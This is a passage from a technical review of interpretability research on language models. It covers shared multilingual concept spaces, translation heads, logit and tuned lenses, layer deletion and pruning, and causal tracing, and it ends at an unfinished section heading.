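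*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes a stronger case for English because it also reports an intervention, in which models were steered by adding vectors to their hidden states. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was reading and writing. The English bias therefore affects what a model does and isn't just a product of the logit lens. But English vectors would also work best in a concept space learned mainly from English, so the experiment doesn't show that models translate into English as an intermediate step.

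Other researchers doubt that the sharing goes very far. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that large models do much of their processing in a separate subspace for each language, which would explain why they sometimes answer the same question differently in two languages. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) says that most studies place these features in the first and last layers, but its own answer is that they are everywhere. These views are compatible with sharing across languages if concepts and languages occupy different directions of the same hidden state.

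### Changing the language without changing the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether they do. In the simplest case, a hidden state would be the sum of two parts:

h = concept part + language part

If the two parts lie along separate directions, changing one does not change the other. Dumas and colleagues gave the 32-layer Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the final position from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and let the remaining layers run.

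Copying at layers before 12 had no effect, and the model answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to 16 made it answer "lemon" in Italian, and copying at later layers made it answer "book" in Italian. By layer 12, the final position evidently held the output language but not yet the word to translate. The later layers could still get "lemon" from the earlier part of the prompt, which the copying had not changed.

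This order alone doesn't prove that the concept is independent of language. The model could still represent "lemon" in a specifically French form and map that form to Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues collected hidden states for words such as "book" from prompts in several source languages, averaged them for each word, and inserted the average at the position of the word to be translated. Llama 2 translated words better from these averages, which should have been incoherent mixtures if each language had its own form of the concept. One possible reason for the improvement is that averaging removes ambiguity. French "livre" can mean a book or a pound, but the German and Italian words for a book can't mean a pound.

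This is the best evidence here for a shared space, because it shows that the model can use one vector in place of several language-specific ones. Results were similar in six other models, including Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. A model could also write a definition of the concept from the averaged vector. Inserting the average worked only up to about layer 15, which fits the earlier finding that the concept reaches the final position around layer 16. However, the tests covered only single words with simple meanings. The order of the two steps also isn't fixed, as Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

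### Heads for translating words

A concept can reach the final position only through attention heads. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in Llama 2 7B. They gave the model prompts such as "English: cloud" followed by the word for Chinese, and counterfactual prompts in which "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. Then, one head at a time, they swapped in the head's output from the counterfactual prompt and measured how much the score of the correct translation changed.

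Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score by more than 1%. They were concentrated in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. As in the pruned translation encoders of the previous section, a few heads did most of the work. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues removed the most important heads, but stayed within 2% when they removed random ones. They sorted the important heads by what they attended to:

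- Source heads attended to the word to be translated.
- Indicator heads attended to cues such as the names of the languages and the colons.
- Positional heads attended mostly to neighbouring tokens.

The same heads were important for many language pairs. Pairs with a source or target language in common shared over 60% of their important heads, and the two directions of one pair shared over 70%. This is evidence that the model uses many of the same heads across languages, but it doesn't show that a source head copies the same vector for "cloud" as for "nuage".

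Zhang and colleagues found that MLPs began to matter after layer 15. When the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the MLP outputs in layers 16 to 26 were closer to the English word than to the word in any other language. They suggest that the model uses English as a bridge, but their evidence comes from a single word. They also compared the MLP outputs with vectors from the output matrix, so their method is no better than the logit lens at distinguishing English from a concept space close to English.

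They also trained only the 64 most important heads on translation data, which raised BLEU from Chinese to English from 15.6 to 21.3, slightly above the 20.4 from training the whole model. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 45.9%, whereas full training lowered it to 42.6%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights raised Chinese-to-English BLEU only to 16.9. From German to English, though, training random weights produced much of the gain, raising BLEU from 24.8 to 32.5, compared with 37.1 for the chosen heads.

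### Separate heads for language and meaning

The test that replaces the language's name with "Nothing" leaves the source word in the prompt, so it should be best at finding heads that respond to the choice of target language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) designed two tests to separate the choice of language from preserving meaning. Their prompts gave a model five sentences with translations and then a sixth sentence to translate, with no instructions. In one corrupted version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages, so they no longer showed which language to use. In the other, the examples were random sentences in the right language, so they no longer showed that the answer should keep the source's meaning.

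For each head, Lasnier and colleagues inserted its average output from intact prompts into a corrupted one and measured the gain for the correct next token:

Δ = log p(correct token, with the head patched) − log p(correct token, without the patch)

Heads with a high Δ in the mixed-language test are language heads, and those with a high Δ in the random-sentence test are translation heads. Across 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. They were mostly the same heads in every direction.

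The comparison in Gemma 3 12B used the top 5% of heads on each test. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.13. Because the groups are the same size, this means about 23% of each group is also in the other. Random groups of this size would share about 5%, so the two groups are mostly separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

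Lasnier and colleagues also applied their tests to Llama 2 7B. Four of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues had identified as most important were language heads. The fifth, in the last layer, had almost no effect on either test.

Steering with the outputs of a few heads is enough to make a model translate. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only a sentence marked as a question, with no instruction or examples showing that it should be translated. As the model generated text, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads to the residual stream. The model then translated about as well as it did when told which languages to use. Steering with only one of the two groups gave poor translations.

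The translation heads' vectors worked almost as well when they came from a different pair of languages, except for pairs that involved Wolof, which the model handles badly. The language heads' vectors determined the target language. Lasnier and colleagues applied the output matrix to vectors from the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The top language head's vectors gave words such as "French" and "Québec" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili, while the top translation head's vectors gave a jumble of words in many scripts.

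These transferable vectors are averages over many different sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of the one being translated and aren't good evidence of a shared space for meaning. They seem to act like an instruction to say the same thing in another language, much as the function-vector heads of the previous section carry a task such as "give the opposite". The instruction is the same for all language pairs, and other parts of the model have to supply the content.

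The effect of removing heads depended on the direction of translation. When Gemma translated out of English, setting 1% of the language heads to zero stopped it from writing in the target language, and it switched between languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads did more gradual damage, and the model repeated source text and translated poorly. When Gemma translated into English, it kept writing English whichever heads were removed, but its translations became much worse without the translation heads. English seems to be its default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages.

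### Testing for an interlingua

An interlingua is a language-neutral representation of a text's meaning. A system converts the source text into this form, then produces the translation from it. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that language models translate largely this way, using features they also use for tasks in a single language. They tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B.

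If it is right, translation quality should depend on how well a model handles each language, with little effect from the particular pair. They fitted this equation to BLEU scores for 18 languages:

BLEU(S, T) = a · skill(S) + b · skill(T) + c

S is the source language and T is the target. When skill was measured by a multilingual version of MMLU, the equation explained 73.9% of the variation for Llama and 51.0% for Aya. Adding a term for the product of the two skills raised Llama's figure to 74.1% and left Aya's unchanged. These results are consistent with an interlingua but are weak evidence for one, because a model with a separate mechanism for every language pair could show the same pattern if each mechanism worked better for languages that were common in its training data.

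Their second test looked for heads whose output depends on the source sentence. They fixed a correct translation r and compared its probability after the matching source sentence and after a different one:

M = log p(r | matching source) − log p(r | different source)

They then estimated how much each head contributed to M in all 56 directions among eight languages, including English, Turkish, Arabic and Hindi, using gradients instead of a separate run for every head. As a control, they used cases where neither source sentence matched the translation. In Llama, the average effect across all heads was 3.0 times as large as in the control, and across the top ten heads it was 5.2 times as large. The figures for Aya were 2.5 and 4.3. Effects were also several times larger than in controls where source and target were in the same language, so the heads do more than help copy a sentence or write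 fluently.

The most important heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama's 32 layers, and in layers 15 to 20 of Aya. In Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, the concept reached the final position at a similar depth. Some heads were among the top 20 in all 56 translation directions, and the top heads nearly always pushed the score the same way.

Because the source sentence was changed, these heads carry something about its content, unlike the averaged vectors from Lasnier and colleagues. But Brinton and colleagues measured each translation direction separately. They didn't swap the heads' outputs between languages, which Dumas and colleagues had done with hidden states. Their result shows that the same heads work for many language pairs, but not whether those heads carry the same vectors for each pair. They also patched only the last token before the translation, so they could have missed heads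 that act at earlier tokens.

Replacing the ten most helpful heads with their average outputs lowered BLEU in all eight target languages, by about twice as much as replacing random heads in the same layers. It also made both models worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the multilingual knowledge test, but had a smaller effect on distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The heads therefore contribute to more than translation, though not equally to every language task. This is again evidence that tasks share machinery, but not necessarily features, since a head that brings relevant content to the final position could help with both translation and factual questions while using different features for each.

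The third test used Xhosa, a language with little training data. If translation goes through a shared space, a model that learns to read Xhosa better should translate it better, even without seeing translations. Brinton and colleagues trained Llama on 100 million tokens of either ordinary text, 80% of it Xhosa, or paired Xhosa and English sentences. The BLEU score for translation from Xhosa to English rose from 16.84 to 24.81 with ordinary text and to 24.88 with paired sentences. In TinyAya 3B, ordinary text produced 73% as much improvement as paired sentences.

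This result is harder to explain if the model has to learn a separate mapping for each language pair, because the new text contained no translations. However, both models could already translate some Xhosa, so they may have had such a mapping before, and the new text may only have improved its input. Brinton and colleagues accept that models probably combine an interlingua with other mechanisms, and that the shared features may not have formed without translated text in the original training data.

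## When the prediction forms: decoding and removing layers

In the translation experiments, the logit lens showed English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 while the model was translating French into Chinese. On ordinary text, the same tool shows the layer at which the model's next word first becomes the top prediction. Researchers have also deleted, swapped and skipped whole layers to see which ones the prediction depends on. The two approaches can give different depths, because a word may become the top prediction before the model has run all the layers that the prediction depends on.

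### How the logit lens works

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the 48-layer version of GPT-2 favours after layer 30 for "The capital of France is". They take the hidden state at "is", apply the model's final normalisation, multiply by the output matrix W and apply the softmax:

lens(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the top layer, these probabilities are the model's actual prediction. At a lower layer, they are the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing, because the final hidden state is h(l) plus everything those layers add.

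A blogger introduced the method in 2020 with GPT-2, whose decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the method much less reliable on other models. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable words before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

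The middle layers of these models may still contain plenty of information about the next word. The output matrix is suited to the form this information takes in the top layer, and Barez and colleagues point out that earlier hidden states may be organised very differently. Suppose W reads the score for "Paris" from dimension 1, but the middle layers store that information in dimension 2 until a later layer moves it. The lens would miss "Paris" in the middle layers, although a probe could find it there. This may be why the lens did worse than trained probes on the "promise" sentences in the section on probing.

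Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Later layers may add much the same vector to every hidden state, which the lens leaves out. The directions in which hidden states vary also drift from layer to layer, and a few dimensions with very large values make the mismatch worse. As a result, the lens gives some tokens too much probability and others too little, even on average over a long text. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over many positions and compared the averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

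KL(p, q) = Σ p(t) · log₂(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here p is the final layer's average prediction and q is the lens's. The divergence is 0 if they match. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens adds a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l) for each layer:

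tuned lens(l) = softmax(W · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

The vector b(l) stands in for what later layers add on average, and A(l) converts the directions used at layer l into those used by the output matrix. Belrose and colleagues started from the plain logit lens, then adjusted A(l) and b(l) to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own final prediction, keeping the model's weights fixed. Because they trained the lens to match the model's prediction rather than the true next word, training did little to teach it things about language that the model hadn't learned.

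The tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model tested. A correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, so the form of the information seems to change gradually.

But the tuned lens is a trained probe, so it may rely on information the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased them one by one from the model's hidden states. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction with a large effect on the lens also had a large effect on the model.

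This is good evidence that the tuned lens and the model use the same information. It doesn't show that the model has already formed a prediction at layer 18, because the tuned lens is trained to anticipate what later layers will do. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) preferred the logit lens in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* because they wanted to know how close a hidden state was to an answer the output matrix could read, not what it would become after more processing. If "Paris" appears at layer 12 with the tuned lens and at layer 24 with the logit lens, both results can be right.

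### Which words appear first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses to trace predictions through four left-to-right models. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first guess from word frequencies and then refine the guess.

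"Guess" may be too strong a word, because common words would also rank highest if the hidden state contained little information about the next word. In that case, a lens trained to match the final predictions does best by predicting average word frequencies. Gupta and colleagues trained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but the result could still reflect either an early guess or a lack of information.

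In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. On factual questions that the models answered correctly, one-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. When the answer had several tokens, its first token did so around layer 25 in both models.

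In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of longer answers appeared around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. The later tokens don't need the same recall, because the text already contains most of the answer. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York", the model can add "City" without using any facts about the statue. The sets of prompts also differed, with 409 for first tokens and 924 for third tokens. The first token is therefore the best guide to when a recalled fact is ready for output. In these two models, it appeared between halfway and about 85% of the way through the layers.

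Gupta and colleagues used the lens on multiple-choice questions and found that the valid options (A, B, C and D) moved into the top ranks in the first half of the model, before one of them became the top prediction in the second half. To support this result with an intervention, they took the hidden state at the final position of a sentiment task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied it into an MMLU question at the same layer. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this in its early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. The switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

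### How MLPs raise a word's score

A lens decodes the running total after a layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, decoded what single MLP neurons add to it. Leaving out normalisation, a neuron with activation n(u) and output vector v(u) changes the score of token t by:

score change = n(u) · (w(t) · v(u))

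Here w(t) is the output matrix's vector for token t. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a neuron that adds 1 to the score of "tea" and leaves the score of "car" unchanged multiplies the probability of "tea" relative to "car" by about 2.7.

The product w(t) · v(u) doesn't depend on the text, so Geva and colleagues could rank the vocabulary for a neuron without running the model. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of ten random neurons per layer, in the 12-layer GPT-2 and in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom".

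In GPT-2, the students matched 37% of the top tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, they matched 55%, compared with 23%. Neurons whose top tokens fit a pattern occurred at every depth. The outputs of whole MLPs were harder to interpret. Leaving out patterns of very common words and punctuation, the students matched only 12% of these outputs' top tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model.

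To see how one word overtakes another, Geva and colleagues analysed the ten most active neurons per layer in a 24-layer GPT-2. When the model's eventual prediction became the top-scoring word for good, these neurons raised its score by 1.3 on average, and the strongest raised it by 8.5. When a word lost the top position, their average effect on its score was only 0.1. Words therefore seem to lose the top position mainly because MLPs raise the scores of other words. In the last two layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the top-scoring word's score.

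Changing the neurons' activations also changed what the model wrote. Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the share of GPT-2's continuations that were toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Deleting and swapping layers

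Language models make mostly the same predictions after a layer is deleted, which suggests that a layer doesn't need exactly the input the previous one normally produces. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers by either deleting one layer, so that its input passed straight to the next, or swapping two adjacent layers. Without any retraining, 72 to 95% of the models' top predictions stayed the same. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

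The first layer was an exception. Deleting it left the models spreading their predictions over many unrelated tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2.

From these results and others, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Approximate place | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer is disastrous, and heads attend more to the previous five tokens than in later layers |
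| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out properties of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn those properties into candidate words | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the lens approaches the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove what no longer helps | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs are large |

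The evidence for detokenization includes an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that collects the parts of a split word. At the last token of a four-token word, the head attended most to the word's first token, but it did not do this for four unrelated tokens. To test for prediction ensembling, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token was "ing". Probes that used several neurons that promote "ing" did better than any single-neuron probe, which is consistent with many neurons each contributing part of the prediction.

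The middle boundary is less certain because the evidence for it depends heavily on the output matrix. The logit lens can miss predictions that are still in another form, and Lad and colleagues used the same matrix to identify promoting neurons. What looks like the start of prediction may therefore partly be existing predictions changing form. Lad and colleagues also describe the boundaries as fuzzy and the stages as averages over many tokens. In Gupta and colleagues' results, for example, "the" may become the top prediction at layer 5, while the first token of a long answer takes 20 more layers.

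The name "sharpening" also only partly fits the last stage. In some Pythia models, the lens's predictions became less certain in the final layers. Curth and colleagues saw something similar in almost all their models, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. They gave the models short stories about relatives that ended just before a word such as "grandson". Family words had a very high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers, then lost some of it in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the hardest stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the end, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Its training on a different prompt format may explain part of that drop.

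### What late layers affect

Lad and colleagues measured the effect of losing a layer on the prediction. Csordás and colleagues also measured its effect on the layers that follow. They ran Llama 3.1 70B twice on the same text, skipping one layer in the second run, and calculated how much the output of each later layer changed:

change(l) = ‖r(l) − r′(l)‖ / ‖r(l)‖

Here r(l) is what layer l adds in the normal run, and r′(l) is what it adds when the model has skipped an earlier layer. The measure is the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that a layer needed only occasionally still counts.

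Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed the outputs of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently of one another.

As the first section explained, most late layers barely affect hidden states at later positions. Csordás and colleagues found that they barely affect the predictions at those positions either. Around the middle of the model, the layers' outputs, especially those of the attention parts, also became much smaller relative to the residual stream, and they grew again only in the last few layers. The logit lens's predictions began to approach the final prediction around the same point.

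The relative size drops partly because the residual stream vector gets longer as layers add to it, so an output of the same length changes it less in later layers. The skipping experiments are better evidence because they test what the model does without the layer.

The main analyses used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The same pattern appeared in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and in the instruction-tuned 70B model, and less strongly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) likewise reports that later training doesn't change which layers are important for mathematics. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers relied little on one another's results from previous positions, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

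### Whether harder problems use more layers

A transformer has no loop within a single prediction, so if one step of a problem needs the result of another, that result has to come from a lower layer. A later section covers the formal limits this places on two-step questions. If models solved long problems in this way, longer problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

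depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l), summed over all layers l

The score is an average layer number, like the centre of gravity that Tenney and colleagues used for probes, with each layer l weighted by e(l), the effect that skipping it has on later positions. The score hardly changed between easy and hard mathematics problems, or between factual questions with fewer and more steps, with 20 examples at each difficulty level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found no systematic link between difficulty and depth, but describes its own measures as somewhat unstable.

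Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly, using stories that linked two people through a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. The answer was always a single token. In the smaller models, correct answers started to appear in the logit lens at about the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they appeared several layers earlier for short chains.

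They also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to trace where this information went. When the chain was longer, the information generally began to spread between positions at an earlier layer. Models can therefore use more layers on a harder problem by starting earlier, without needing the late layers to combine steps, which would fit both sets of results. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer, as Csordás and colleagues did, may also hide a difference that appears at one decisive token.

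Training also affects how models use their depth. GPT-2 and Pythia models adjusted their depth to the difficulty more clearly after Curth and colleagues trained them on the family stories, especially when training did not have to preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, though they examined only four examples closely. Further training on the same kind of arithmetic had little effect on how Llama 3.2 3B used its layers.

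Csordás and colleagues also cite the linear maps they fitted between two Qwen 2.5 models, where layers at the same relative depth matched best. But the test scored each map by the size of its error relative to the size of the hidden state, so it could miss a small difference that later layers depend on.

### Small changes with large effects

Pruning, which means permanently removing parts of a model to make it smaller, runs into the same problem. Many pruning methods look for layers that barely change the direction of the hidden state:

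cosine score(l) = 1 − cos(h(l−1), h(l)), averaged over many tokens

A layer can be essential even when a score near 0 suggests that it does little. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any small positive score, there is a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has that score. The transformer labels every text correctly with the layer and every text incorrectly without it.

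If a layer adds a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to a hidden state of length 10, its cosine score is about 0.00005. But if a later MLP detects that small vector and adds a large one in response, removing the first layer removes both vectors. Another layer can have a high score because it makes large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

Hinostroza and colleagues measured a layer's relevance by what its removal does to accuracy:

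relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 65% to 45% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, that layer has a relevance of 0.5. Layer 16 of the 32-layer model OLMo was crucial by this measure, although its cosine score was very low. Removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

The cosine score and the actual change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Among the 28 middle layers of each model, the cosine score gave the wrong rank 93.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for random ranks. This is a strict test, since even a good measure will often miss by one or two places. When only substantial errors were counted, the cosine score was wrong 53.6% of the time.

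A layer's relevance also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming dataset. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics dataset and lowered it by 6% on the programming dataset.

### Pruning, facts and mathematics

These results complicate a well-known finding by Gromov and colleagues, who pruned layers with low cosine scores from Llama 2 70B. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU held up at first, but accuracy fell immediately on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Gromov and colleagues concluded that reasoning depends more on the deeper layers than factual recall does.

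Hinostroza and colleagues saw the same split when they pruned Llama 3 8B by cosine score. When they chose layers by accuracy instead, HellaSwag stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and GSM8K hardly changed after they removed two. Much of the original difference on HellaSwag therefore came from removing the wrong layers. Mathematics still seems more sensitive, but GSM8K also requires a written solution, while MMLU requires only one letter. If pruning gave each token a 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong token ruined the answer, a 100-token solution would be correct only 37% of the time.

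Pruning more layers also lowers accuracy on factual tests. Removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers cut its MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 44.1% when the layers were chosen by cosine score, but only to 63.0% when they were chosen by accuracy on MMLU training questions. The model can evidently answer most of these questions without a quarter of its layers, provided the removed layers are chosen for the task.

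Retraining makes the choice of which layers to remove matter less. After brief further training, models that had lost a random quarter of their layers did nearly as well as models pruned by either score. With half the layers removed, the methods again differed clearly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, models scored 42.2 when pruned by accuracy, 31.2 when pruned by cosine score, and 20.5 when pruned at random.

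### Why a model can survive the loss of a useful layer

A layer may contribute to an answer in the intact model even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. As with attention heads, the same word may still rank first but by a smaller margin, or other layers may make up for the loss. The next section covers such backup routes for facts. The test may also leave out the cases that need the layer. Common words are easy to predict, so an average over ordinary text could hide the effect of removing a layer that matters mainly for rare names.

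Lad and colleagues favour an explanation based on the residual stream for why a model can lose a layer and still predict the same word. A layer's input also passes around it, so training can produce many fairly short paths through the model. Deleting one layer breaks only some of these paths, and on this account the others contribute enough to keep the same word most likely.

Adding up the effects of removing single layers doesn't give the effect of removing them together. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less relevant, so their pruning method measures the relevance of the remaining layers again after every removal.

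### Wasted layers or separate work

Csordás and colleagues accept that the late layers affect the current prediction but consider much of this work wasteful. They argue that only the few most probable words matter in practice, so the half of the model that makes fine adjustments to the probabilities would be better used to combine intermediate results into more complex ones.

The late layers make fine adjustments, but they also help decide which word the model predicts. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, nouns, verbs and the first tokens of factual answers often became the top prediction only in the second half of the layers. Greater depth also seems to help. Across 132 openly available models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones did better on benchmarks, even after accounting for layer width.

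Late layers can also influence later tokens through the text the model generates, because each new token becomes part of the next input. If a late layer changes "Paris" to "Lyon", everything the model generates afterwards can change. Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed, so their skipping experiments measured only the influence that passes through attention to earlier hidden states.

The evidence therefore favours the view that these layers do separate work on the current token rather than sit idle, at least in the Llama models. There is a stronger case that the layers are used inefficiently. The pruning results suggest that a model with fewer layers could do much of the same work on a given task, especially after retraining, even if every layer contributes something in the original.

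## Activation patching: which layers a fact needs

Deleting a whole layer changes the computation at every token position, so it can't show where a model handles one particular fact. With activation patching, researchers can change a single hidden state, or the output of one attention part or MLP, at just one position. The best-known version is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their results popularised the view that models store facts in their middle MLPs, but later studies have cast doubt on the simple form of that view.

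### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is Seattle.

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model now has only a damaged version of the subject and will usually get the answer wrong.
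- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with its saved clean version and lets the later layers continue from there.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.55 after restoring the hidden state at "Needle" in some layer. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect is 0.45, so restoring this one state recovers a little over half of the lost probability. The indirect effects of different states don't add up to the total effect, because the same information passes through many states.

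### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, completed correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, their collection of about 22,000 facts, which most later studies also use. They repeated each corrupted run with ten samples of noise. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs, and the noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points (the total effect), to 8.4%.

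Restoring a single hidden state had a strong effect in two places. One was at the final position in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its output there. The other was at the last subject token in the middle layers. The average indirect effect at this early site peaked at 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect, at layer 15. (The studies in this section number layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth, a third of the way up.)

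To compare MLPs with attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of one or the other. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs, around layer 17, and at 1.6 points for attention. At the final position, attention had the larger effect, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the final position.

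Individual facts often departed from the average. The model relied on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric" to place the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, and on "Windows" to name the maker of Windows Media Player. For some prompts, no position within the subject had a strong effect. The best layer also varied from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer for each fact separately, at the last subject token, the average gain was about 11 points, though picking the best of 48 layers inflates this figure somewhat.

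The overall pattern was similar in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. But in these two models, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token than it did in GPT-2 XL.

### What happens when researchers restore several layers at once

Restoring ten layers together makes the location less precise. The MLP peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22. If only one of those layers mattered, it would still raise the effect in all ten windows that include it and look like a broad region.

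Restoring adjacent MLPs together also gave a higher peak in GPT-2 XL than adding up the effects of restoring each one alone. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. When they restored one MLP at a time, they found only a weak peak around layer 15.

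Part of the reason is that the same increase in a token's score can raise its probability by different amounts. Suppose "Seattle" starts at 1%, and restoring each of two layers adds 2 to its score while all other scores stay the same. Restoring either layer alone raises the probability to about 7%, a gain of 6 percentage points, so the separate gains total 12 points. Restoring both raises it to about 36%, a gain of 35 points.

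But windows usually inflated the peak even when Zhang and Nanda measured scores directly, so this can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that several layers together do something none can do alone. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the effects of that are too small to see.

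### Sufficient and necessary layers

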